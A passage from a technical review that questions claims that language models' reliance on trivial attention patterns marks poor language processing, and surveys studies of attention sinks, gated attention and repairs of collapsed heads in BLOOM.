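- Larger models follow the patterns less than smaller ones.
- Larger models also predict text better and resemble human readers more.

Gao and colleagues conclude that a lower score indicates better language perception. They also conclude that the models' language perception is not ideal, because the models resemble non-native readers more than native ones.

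The point about information holds for the tables but not for what a head copies while following them. The only evidence that reliance falls with model size is a single drop between LLaMA 13B and 30B. The remaining arguments are the comparison between readers and the link to better prediction.

### Why non-native readers might score higher

Native readers looked back less often, and this alone could lower their scores. R squared depends on how many jumps there are as well as on where they go, because a table with few jumps is mostly noise. Suppose that a share $p$ of the cells belongs to a trivial pattern, and that a reader makes on average $\lambda_1$ jumps to each of these cells and $\lambda_0$ to each of the others. If the jumps are independent of each other, the variance of the count in a cell equals its mean, and over many sentences

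$$R^2 \approx \frac{p(1-p)(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)^2}{p(1-p)(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)^2+\bar\lambda}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average number of jumps per cell. In a ten-word sentence, 17 of the 45 cells below the diagonal belong to a pattern. A reader with $\lambda_1 = 0.12$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.02$ looks back 2.6 times per sentence and scores 0.039. A second reader with exactly the same preferences who looks back twice as often scores 0.075. In proportion, the gap between these two invented readers is slightly larger than the real gap between the groups.

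The ceiling is also lower for native readers (0.156) than for non-native readers (0.246), so native readers' jumps are harder to predict by any means. Dividing the mean reliance scores by these ceilings, as the researchers did for resemblance, gives 0.30 for native readers and 0.36 for non-native readers. The non-native score is then 20% higher than the native one, down from 89%.

Even a real difference in where readers look could have several explanations. A non-native reader might return to the previous word because it was unfamiliar, or to check how it fits with the current one. In both cases, the reader is processing the language, although the jump follows a trivial pattern. Some short jumps back may only correct an eye movement that went too far. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism behind the models' resemblance to non-native readers is unclear.

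They also did not measure how well each person understood the text. They assumed that native readers understand English better, which is reasonable for the groups as a whole. But the groups differ in other ways too, so comparing them does not show that a person who follows the patterns more understands less. Participants in the experiment answered ten multiple-choice questions after each article, so researchers could test whether people with higher reliance scores gave fewer correct answers within each group. Neither study reports such a test.

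### Do models with lower scores predict better?

Gao and colleagues used prediction loss to measure model quality and found that models that predicted the articles better also resembled human readers more. Across nine models, the correlation between loss and resemblance was −0.875 for native readers and −0.917 for non-native readers.

Both correlations depend heavily on GPT-2 large, which has by far the highest loss and the lowest resemblance. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published figures are −0.58 and −0.70, and neither is significant at the 0.05 level. The other eight models are closely related, since four are LLaMA models and four are tuned versions of them. GPT-2's loss is also hard to compare with theirs, because the 2023 study measured loss per token and GPT-2 splits text into tokens differently. A referee of the 2025 study raised this problem, and the researchers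 switched to loss per word.

Larger models also have an advantage in the resemblance regression because they have more heads as predictors. With about 7,400 cells, random predictors would give LLaMA 7B about 2.8% of the native readers' ceiling and LLaMA 65B about 5.6%. This difference could account for up to about three of the 11 percentage points between the two models.

These correlations concern how closely models resemble readers, not how much they rely on trivial patterns. In the supplement to the 2025 study, Gao and colleagues list both the reliance score and the loss per word for 11 models, which allows a more direct test. If less reliance were a sign of better language processing, models with lower scores should have lower losses. The correlation between the two should then be strongly positive, but it is 0.14.

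The four base LLaMA models do fit the claim. The 30B and 65B versions have lower reliance and lower loss than the 7B and 13B versions. But this is essentially one comparison between two pairs of models, and the pattern breaks down outside it:

| Model | Reliance score | Loss per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.436 | 5.27 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.454 | 4.81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.477 | 5.78 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.499 | 4.87 |

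GPT-2 large has the lowest reliance of all 11 models but predicts worse than every base LLaMA model. Vicuna 13B has lower reliance than LLaMA 13B, the model it was tuned from, and a much higher loss. Loss on plain articles is not a fair measure of a model tuned for conversation, so Vicuna may still be better at its own task. But the five base models don't support the claim either, because GPT-2 large makes the correlation between reliance and loss negative (−0.49).

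These figures give no evidence that a model's reliance score helps us judge its quality once we know its size. Eleven models are too few to rule this out, however, and GPT-2's score is not fully comparable with LLaMA's. A larger model could predict better and have a lower reliance score for separate reasons.

### Are the patterns absent from human eye movements?

In the 2025 article, Gao and colleagues state that similar trivial patterns "were not observed in human eye movement data". They suggest that larger models, which have lower reliance scores, may therefore be more plausible as models of human cognition. The article covers only native readers and gives no reliance scores for them.

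This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, which used the same recordings of native readers. Those readers' mean score of 0.047 is low but not zero. The study also compares how strongly native and non-native readers follow the patterns, and non-native readers could not follow them more strongly if human eye movements contained no such patterns.

The low human scores don't support the 2025 statement, because they are not comparable with the models' scores of between 0.44 and 0.50. A model's score in the 2025 study comes from combining dozens of heads, while a reader has only one table of jumps, and most of its cells are zero.

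The participant who read the sentence about Mars jumped back twice, and both jumps follow a trivial pattern. The jump from "humans" to "Could" goes to the previous word, which is also the first word, and the jump from "Mars" to "on" goes to the previous word. With the patterns combined in one table and the diagonal left out, R squared is still only 0.10, because nine of the 11 cells that belong to a pattern contain no jump. A low score therefore doesn't show that a reader's eye movements don't follow the patterns.

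One sentence from one reader can't show how common such jumps are, and neither can the published scores. R squared doesn't distinguish positive from negative relationships, so part of a reader's score could come from avoiding some of the marked cells. Counting how many jumps back go to the first word and how many go to the previous word would show how common they are.

### Subtracting the patterns before predicting brain activity

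The 2025 study also compares the models with brain activity. For each of many points in the brain, Gao and colleagues built a table of signals with the same layout as an attention matrix. For each jump back, they put the signal the scanner recorded at that moment in the cell for that pair of words. They then used a layer's attention weights to predict these signals in sentences left out of the fitting. The score is the normalised correlation between predicted and actual signals, taken from each model's best layer.

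Before doing this, they subtracted the trivial patterns from every attention matrix. A standard way to subtract a pattern is to regress a head's weights on the table of marks and keep only what the regression can't explain:

$$\tilde a^h_c = a^h_c - (\alpha_h + \beta_h m_c)$$

Here $m_c$ is the mark in cell $c$, and $\alpha_h$ and $\beta_h$ are the constant and coefficient for head $h$. The remaining weights and any weighted sum of them are uncorrelated with the marks, so the heads can no longer predict any part of the brain data that follows the trivial patterns.

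The supplement gives the scores with and without this step. The second table's title omits the word "normalized", but the caption of the figure plotting the same results describes them as normalised, so the two sets of scores should be comparable.

| Model | Patterns subtracted | Original attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base (124M) | 0.384 | 0.639 | 0.255 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 0.434 | 0.591 | 0.157 |
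| GPT-2 large (774M) | 0.458 | 0.630 | 0.172 |
| GPT-2 xlarge (1.5B) | 0.452 | 0.616 | 0.164 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.583 | 0.671 | 0.088 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.586 | 0.665 | 0.079 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.624 | 0.700 | 0.076 |

About three quarters of the increase in score with model size disappears if the trivial patterns are not subtracted. From GPT-2 base to LLaMA 65B, the score rises by 0.240 with the patterns subtracted and by only 0.061 with the original attention. From LLaMA 7B to 65B, it rises by 0.124 with the subtraction and 0.033 without it, and all of the 0.033 comes between 30B and 65B. With the original attention, the smallest GPT-2 model scores higher than the three larger ones and comes within 0.03 of LLaMA 7B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters.

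Every model predicts brain activity better when the trivial patterns are left in. This counts against the view that the patterns have nothing to do with human processing, because removing something irrelevant should not make the predictions so much worse. The view could still be right, for at least two reasons. Neighbouring words are often grammatically related, so the subtraction may also remove attention that reflects grammar. And each cell of the brain table depends on the reader having made that particular jump, so a model might gain some accuracy just by predicting where readers' eyes go. Predicting the brain data from the table of marks alone, with no language model, would show how much the patterns themselves contribute.

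### The referees' challenge

In the published reviews of *Increasing large language models' alignment with language processing in the human brain*, one referee called the subtraction arbitrary and unusual in the literature. Gao and colleagues replied again that the patterns are irrelevant because all models show them and human eye movements do not. The referee then asked them to test this by repeating the analysis without the subtraction, which produced the scores for the original attention.

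The researchers reported that larger models still matched brain activity better, but that the differences between LLaMA 7B and 13B, and between 13B and 30B, were no longer significant in any brain region. They suggested that small and mid-sized models may be more likely to capture trivial patterns, which would make their predictions of brain activity similar. The referee accepted the revision.

The paper's reliance scores do not fit this explanation well. LLaMA 7B and 13B have almost the same score (0.497 and 0.499), but the 7B model loses nearly twice as much when the patterns are subtracted. GPT-2 large has the lowest reliance score in the study and loses more than any LLaMA model. The reliance score doesn't capture what makes the smaller models so sensitive to the subtraction.

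Removing the patterns quadruples the difference between the smallest and largest model, which is also a problem for the reply about irrelevance. If all models showed the patterns equally, removing them would affect all models similarly and leave the size effect roughly unchanged.

### A later study without the subtraction

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, used the same native readers and much the same method to compare language models with vision-language models, which also learn from images. They tested three pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave each model only the text. They don't report subtracting trivial patterns before predicting eye movements or brain activity. They removed attention to the first word only when comparing the models' attention with each other, because it can dominate such comparisons.

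In two of the pairs, Qwen2 and DeepSeek, the vision-language model predicted readers' jumps back slightly but significantly better than the other model. The difference was not significant in the third pair, Mistral and Idefics2. The two models in each pair predicted activity across the whole brain about equally well, with differences too small to matter by the researchers' criterion.

The study did not measure reliance on trivial patterns, but it showed that models of nearly the same size can differ in how well they match eye movements, so size is not the only influence. It also showed that a model can match eye movements better without matching brain activity better, so a lower reliance score could not indicate that a model is more human-like in general.

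### Instruction tuning and human likeness

Results on instruction tuning conflict more directly. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that tuning slightly reduced the resemblance between models' attention and human eye movements. For example, it fell from 53.0% of the native readers' ceiling for LLaMA 7B to 51.9% for Vicuna 7B, its instruction-tuned version. In 2025, they found that tuning had no significant effect on the match with either eye movements or brain activity during reading.

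Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, compared 8 base models with 17 instruction-tuned ones on three other sets of brain recordings and found that tuning improved the match with brain activity by an average of 6.2%. To find out why, they tuned LLaMA 7B twice on the same examples, once with the instructions and once without. Both versions matched brain activity better than the original model, and the version trained with instructions improved more. Both the extra training text and learning to follow instructions therefore seem to contribute.

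Aw and colleagues predicted brain activity from the models' internal vectors, which contain what the heads have copied, while Gao and colleagues used only the attention weights. The results could therefore differ if tuning changed the content of the vectors but hardly changed where the heads attend. The conflict is also smaller for the models that both studies tested, because Aw and colleagues found little or no gain in some of their larger models, including LLaMA.

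Additional tests in the 2025 study also gave mixed results. When people answered questions about a story they had heard, the base version of LLaMA 3 8B matched their brain activity better than the tuned version, but the tuned version of the 70B model did better than its base version.

Human reading times are even harder to connect with model quality. Aw and colleagues compared how long people spent on each word with how unlikely the word was according to a model's predictions. Tuning generally did not improve this match, and the match had little relation to model size or exam performance, although the match with brain activity rose strongly with size (correlation 0.95). Gao and colleagues themselves cite work by Oh and Schuler in which larger models matched reading times less well. So as a model gets better at predicting text, it can become less like a human reader on one measure and more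 like one on another.

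## Models built to attend less to the first token

To test whether attending less to the first token makes a model better, researchers change the design so that heads need the first token less, train the old and new designs on the same text, and compare the results. Comparing existing models can't settle the question because they differ in many other ways. Researchers have tried three such changes: a constant in the softmax denominator, a learned sink in each head, and a gate on each head's output. They measured first-token attention rather than the regression score of Gao and colleagues, so their experiments cover only one of the three trivial patterns.

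All three changes take over a job that an ordinary sink already does. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score that the softmax turns into the weight $a_{ij}$. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head's weighted average at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j=2}^{i} a_{ij} v_j = g_i \sum_{j=2}^{i} \tilde a_{ij} v_j \qquad g_i = \frac{\sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the weights that the softmax would give if the first token were absent. The factor $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales the head's whole output. When the first token's score is much higher than the others, $g_i$ is close to 0 and the head is idle. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the sink as a learned gate.

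### A constant in the softmax denominator

In a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −3, −4 and −5. With the added constant, the lower set of scores gives weights of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. A head can therefore contribute almost nothing to the output by giving every token a low score, without a sink token.

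Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters that differed only in this constant. The first token's share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%, but perplexity hardly changed, from 22.9 to 22.7. The change was similarly small in a GPT-2 model half the size (31.9 to 31.6) and in a small Llama-style model (17.4 to 17.2). The researchers concluded that the constant had no effect on performance or training stability. That perplexity improved so little when over 90% of first-token attention was removed suggests that this attention is not a sign of poor language processing.

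The figure in the paper's abstract, a fall in first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%, is the share of cases in which the first token received the largest weight, not its share of the attention. It comes from a model with 1.4 billion parameters that also used a new training algorithm. Perplexity was again almost the same (13.4 and 13.3), but the two changes together clearly helped with compression. When the researchers stored the weights with only 4 bits each, perplexity rose to 3,578 in the standard model but only to 13.6 in the modified one. The paper attributes the extreme activations that make compression difficult mainly to the standard training algorithm, and treats them as a separate problem from first-token attention.

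A low share of attention on the first token also doesn't prove that a model can work without it. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from memory, a small model with the same constant still failed. Kaul and colleagues did not run this test.

### A learned sink in each head

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) replace the constant with a term that each head learns in training:

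$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

If $b_h$ is 0, this is the same as adding 1. A head with a large $b_h$ has little effect unless some token gets a high score.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, compared gpt-oss with three other released models. They report that the learned term effectively removes the sink from the real tokens, and that the first token's massive activations disappear too. This is little evidence of how the term affects model quality, because no version of gpt-oss differs only in lacking it.

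The Chinese company MiniMax made such a comparison in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), adding a learned sink to a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. The learned sink absorbed much of the surplus attention in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not consistently improve on texts from agent tasks, such as fixing software. The researchers left the learned sink out of their final design, which they used in the openly released model MiniMax-M3.

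The result may be mixed because $b_h$ is the same for every query, whereas the first token's score can change with the query. A head that already uses the first token as a flexible gate may gain little from a fixed alternative. Ran-Milo and colleagues warn more generally that a sink may form again during training despite a design change meant to prevent it, since sinks can form from different components.

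MiniMax's final design gives the first token no special treatment. A small added component selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each group of heads, and the group can read only those blocks. Early versions forced the component to include the first block. When the researchers removed that rule, it still chose the first block across all layers and heads, and most test scores stayed about the same.

### A gate on each head's output

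The third design leaves the softmax alone and multiplies its result by a separate gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. The best one computes the head's output as

$$z_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the current token's vector, which by then also holds information from earlier text. A simpler variant uses a single number for each head.

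The main experiments used models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer, it fell from 83% to 4%. Quality improved as well, and by more than it did when the researchers spent extra parameters in other ways:

| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
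|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.03 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| 16 more heads per layer | 201M | 5.95 | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 more expert networks | 400M | 5.96 | 58.8 | 52.5 |
| Gate for every entry | 201M | 5.76 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| One gate per head | 1.6M | 5.79 | 60.1 | 54.4 |

The gate's effect was usually smaller in models with 1.7 billion parameters, all of them active, where the researchers narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the total parameter count the same. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.18 without the gate and 6.13 with it, and the MMLU score rose from 59.1 to 59.6. In the 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, which matched parameter counts the same way in 2-billion-parameter models, the gate lowered loss only from 1.964 to 1.957. This reduced perplexity by about 0.7%, compared with 4.4% in the 15-billion-parameter models.

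Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from the same research team, has such a gate. Its attention sinks are weaker than those in the other released models that the 2026 study examined, but they are still present.

### What produces the gain

A gate lowers attention to the first token, but it also adds parameters, makes the head's output a nonlinear function of what the head copies, and gives the head another way to stay idle.

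The extra parameters explain little of the gain. A single gate per head adds 1.6 million parameters to a model of 15 billion and achieves almost 90% of the reduction in perplexity, while extra expert networks with 400 million parameters in total achieve less than a quarter of it.

Nonlinearity appears to matter more. An ordinary head multiplies a token's vector by $W_V$ and then by $W_O$, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix of limited rank. A nonlinear step between the two lets the head compute functions that no single matrix can. A gate placed after $W_O$, where it can't do this, left perplexity almost unchanged at 6.02. Rescaling each head's output to a standard length before $W_O$, which requires no gate and almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.85, about two thirds of the reduction from the best gate.

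The 2025 study also measured first-token attention for several kinds of gate, which makes it possible to compare it with quality directly:

| Gate | First token's share of attention | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| One for every entry of every head | 4.8% | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.79 | 60.1 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.82 | 59.2 |
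| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 | 59.0 |
| Restricted to values from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 5.90 | 60.1 |

Across these seven models, the correlation between the first token's share of attention and perplexity is 0.83, but this doesn't show that attending less to the first token makes a model better. The restricted gate can't come close to zero, so it can't switch a head off, and the first token keeps almost all of its attention. The gate still achieves nearly half of the best gate's reduction in perplexity, and its MMLU score is the same as that of two gates that reduce the first token's share to 30% and 7%.

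The other half of the reduction is harder to attribute to a single cause. A gate that can reach zero lets a head contribute nothing, but it is also more strongly nonlinear than one restricted to values from 0.5 to 1. Qiu and colleagues emphasise that the best gates are close to zero most of the time and depend on the current token, which may filter out irrelevant content.

Sun and colleagues tested gates in models with 7 billion parameters. They varied what information the gate could use, and counted the heads with a sink on the first token:

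| What the gate depends on | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Current vector, one gate per entry | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Current vector, one gate per head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Current vector, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Nothing (fixed after training), one gate per head | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Identity of the current token only | 31.1% | 10.0 |

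Sinks nearly disappear only when the gate can switch off individual heads depending on the context, as the idle-head explanation predicts. But perplexity is about the same in every row. The model whose gate depends only on the token's identity has sinks in 31% of heads and predicts text about as well as the model with sinks in 4.5%.

Results with the constant in the softmax denominator also suggest that lower first-token attention does not, by itself, improve prediction. The constant lets heads stay idle and nearly eliminates attention to the first token, but it adds no parameters and no gate between $W_V$ and $W_O$. Kaul and colleagues found almost no gain from it. Their models were much smaller than those of Qiu and colleagues, so an easier way to stay idle could still matter more in large models.

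### Training stability

The strongest results for the gate concern training stability. In large models, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly during training, especially when the learning rate is high. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without a gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with one. In a longer run with larger batches, training failed completely at the higher rate without a gate, while the gated model achieved its best result at that rate.

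Smaller activations are a more likely reason for the improved stability than lower first-token attention. Training uses limited-precision numbers, and very large activations increase rounding errors. In the 15-billion-parameter models, the gate reduced the average of each layer's largest activation from 1,053 to 94. A gate on the value vectors reduced it to 125 while leaving 30% of attention on the first token, so large activations can shrink without the attention sink disappearing. In the 48-layer model, rescaling each block's output before adding it to the residual stream also restored stable training, with a perplexity of 7.41. Sun and colleagues found that this kind of rescaling hardly changes the share of heads with a sink.

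Simply preventing large activations can make training worse. In the 2026 study, Qiu and colleagues capped the size of every entry in the residual stream. In models without a gate, training failed with a cap of 100 or less, and a cap of 1,000 raised loss from 1.964 to 1.970. In models with a gate, training worked even with a cap of 10, and loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. They conclude that models use these extreme values to rescale the other values, and can do without most of them if they can rescale in another way. This is only indirect evidence about sinks, because the cap acts on activations rather than attention and the researchers don't report first-token shares for the capped models.

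### Long texts

Attention to the first token may cause more problems when developers extend a model to texts longer than those it trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without a gate to read 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, which changes the rotation speeds in RoPE. The scores below are from RULER, a set of tests for finding and combining information in long texts.

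| Length of text | No gate, before extension | Gate, before extension | No gate, after extension | Gate, after extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. The researchers infer that sinks may not hurt performance on texts within the trained length. After the extension, the model without a gate lost more than half its score at 32,000 tokens, while the gated model lost less than a tenth.

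A sink may depend on finely tuned attention scores that no longer fit once the rotation speeds change, while the gate doesn't use those scores. That would explain the long-text results, which are the best evidence in these studies that relying on the first token can be a disadvantage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the gate also changed other things. The restricted gate, which keeps the sink but adds nonlinearity, would have been a useful control, but the researchers report no long-text scores for it.

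### Improving the sink instead of removing it

If attending to a meaningless token were harmful, giving a model a better one should make it worse. The extra sink token that Zhang and colleagues added to diffusion language models had the opposite effect. They also trained versions with the gate of Qiu and colleagues instead, using the same training text. These are averages over the eight tests, calculated from the published scores:

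| Model | Unchanged | Extra sink token | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |
| 0.5 billion, adapted from an ordinary language model | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion, adapted from an ordinary language model | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |

The extra token improved the average in all three cases. The gate helped both small models but clearly harmed the larger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding new parameters to a larger pretrained model may have made training less stable. If so, the problem would lie in adding a gate after pretraining rather than in gates in general, since Qiu and colleagues trained theirs from the start.

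One design gives surplus attention a fixed destination, and the other makes such a destination less necessary. Both can help, and both give heads a reliable way to stay idle. In ordinary language models, the first token already gives heads a way to do this, which may be why these models gain less from such a change.

### Resetting sink heads in BLOOM

In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) tried to make heads attend less to the first token after the model had been trained. The paper examined BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models, and counted a head as collapsed if it gave more than half of its attention to the start of the text. In four versions with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, 31% to 44% of heads were collapsed, and most of these gave more than 80% of their attention to the start.

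BLOOM uses a position method called ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. Head $h$ of $H$, counting from 0, has the score

$$s_{ij} - m_h (i - j) \qquad m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

Most of the collapsed heads have high index numbers. The paper attributes the collapse to steep penalties, but its table shows that these heads have the weakest penalties. In a layer with 16 heads, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens is 71 in head 0 and 0.39 in head 15. A simpler explanation is that heads with strong penalties can't attend to the first token in a long text, so only heads with weak penalties can use it as a sink.

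Schallon repaired the version with 1.7 billion parameters in two rounds. For each collapsed head, Schallon replaced the query, key and value matrices with random numbers and set the output matrix to zero, so that the head had no effect at first. Further training then updated only the reset heads. The number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384.

Prediction improved only on text similar to the new training material. On that material, a small collection of philosophical writing, code and web pages, perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.1. Schallon also repeated the first round with ordinary web text from a collection called C4, and tested all the models on other texts:

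| Model | Perplexity on 12 varied prompts | Perplexity on 50 other C4 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5 | 32.4 |
| Reset, trained on the small collection | 28.8 | 74.1 |
| Reset, trained on C4 | 29.6 | 29.3 |

All 108 heads that Schallon reset in the first round recovered with either training text, so the recovery doesn't depend on a special collection. But each repaired model got better only at predicting the kind of text used to repair it, and got worse on the varied prompts. The model trained on the small collection also inserted web-page code into its answers to unrelated prompts.

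Schallon argues that collapsed heads are unused capacity that researchers should repair instead of pruning. The experiment shows that such heads can learn to attend elsewhere, but not that this improved prediction, because further training on similar text can lower perplexity on its own. One control trained the collapsed heads without resetting them. None recovered after 15 passes through the text, but the paper doesn't report the resulting perplexity, which is needed to separate the effect of the recovered heads from that of further training.

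A further test reset 18 more heads, 14 of them healthy. Perplexity on the training material briefly fell to 12.7, then rose above the original model's level as the model memorised the small collection. First-token attention fell in the healthy heads too, but resetting more heads also gave the model more parameters to train, so this test has the same problem.
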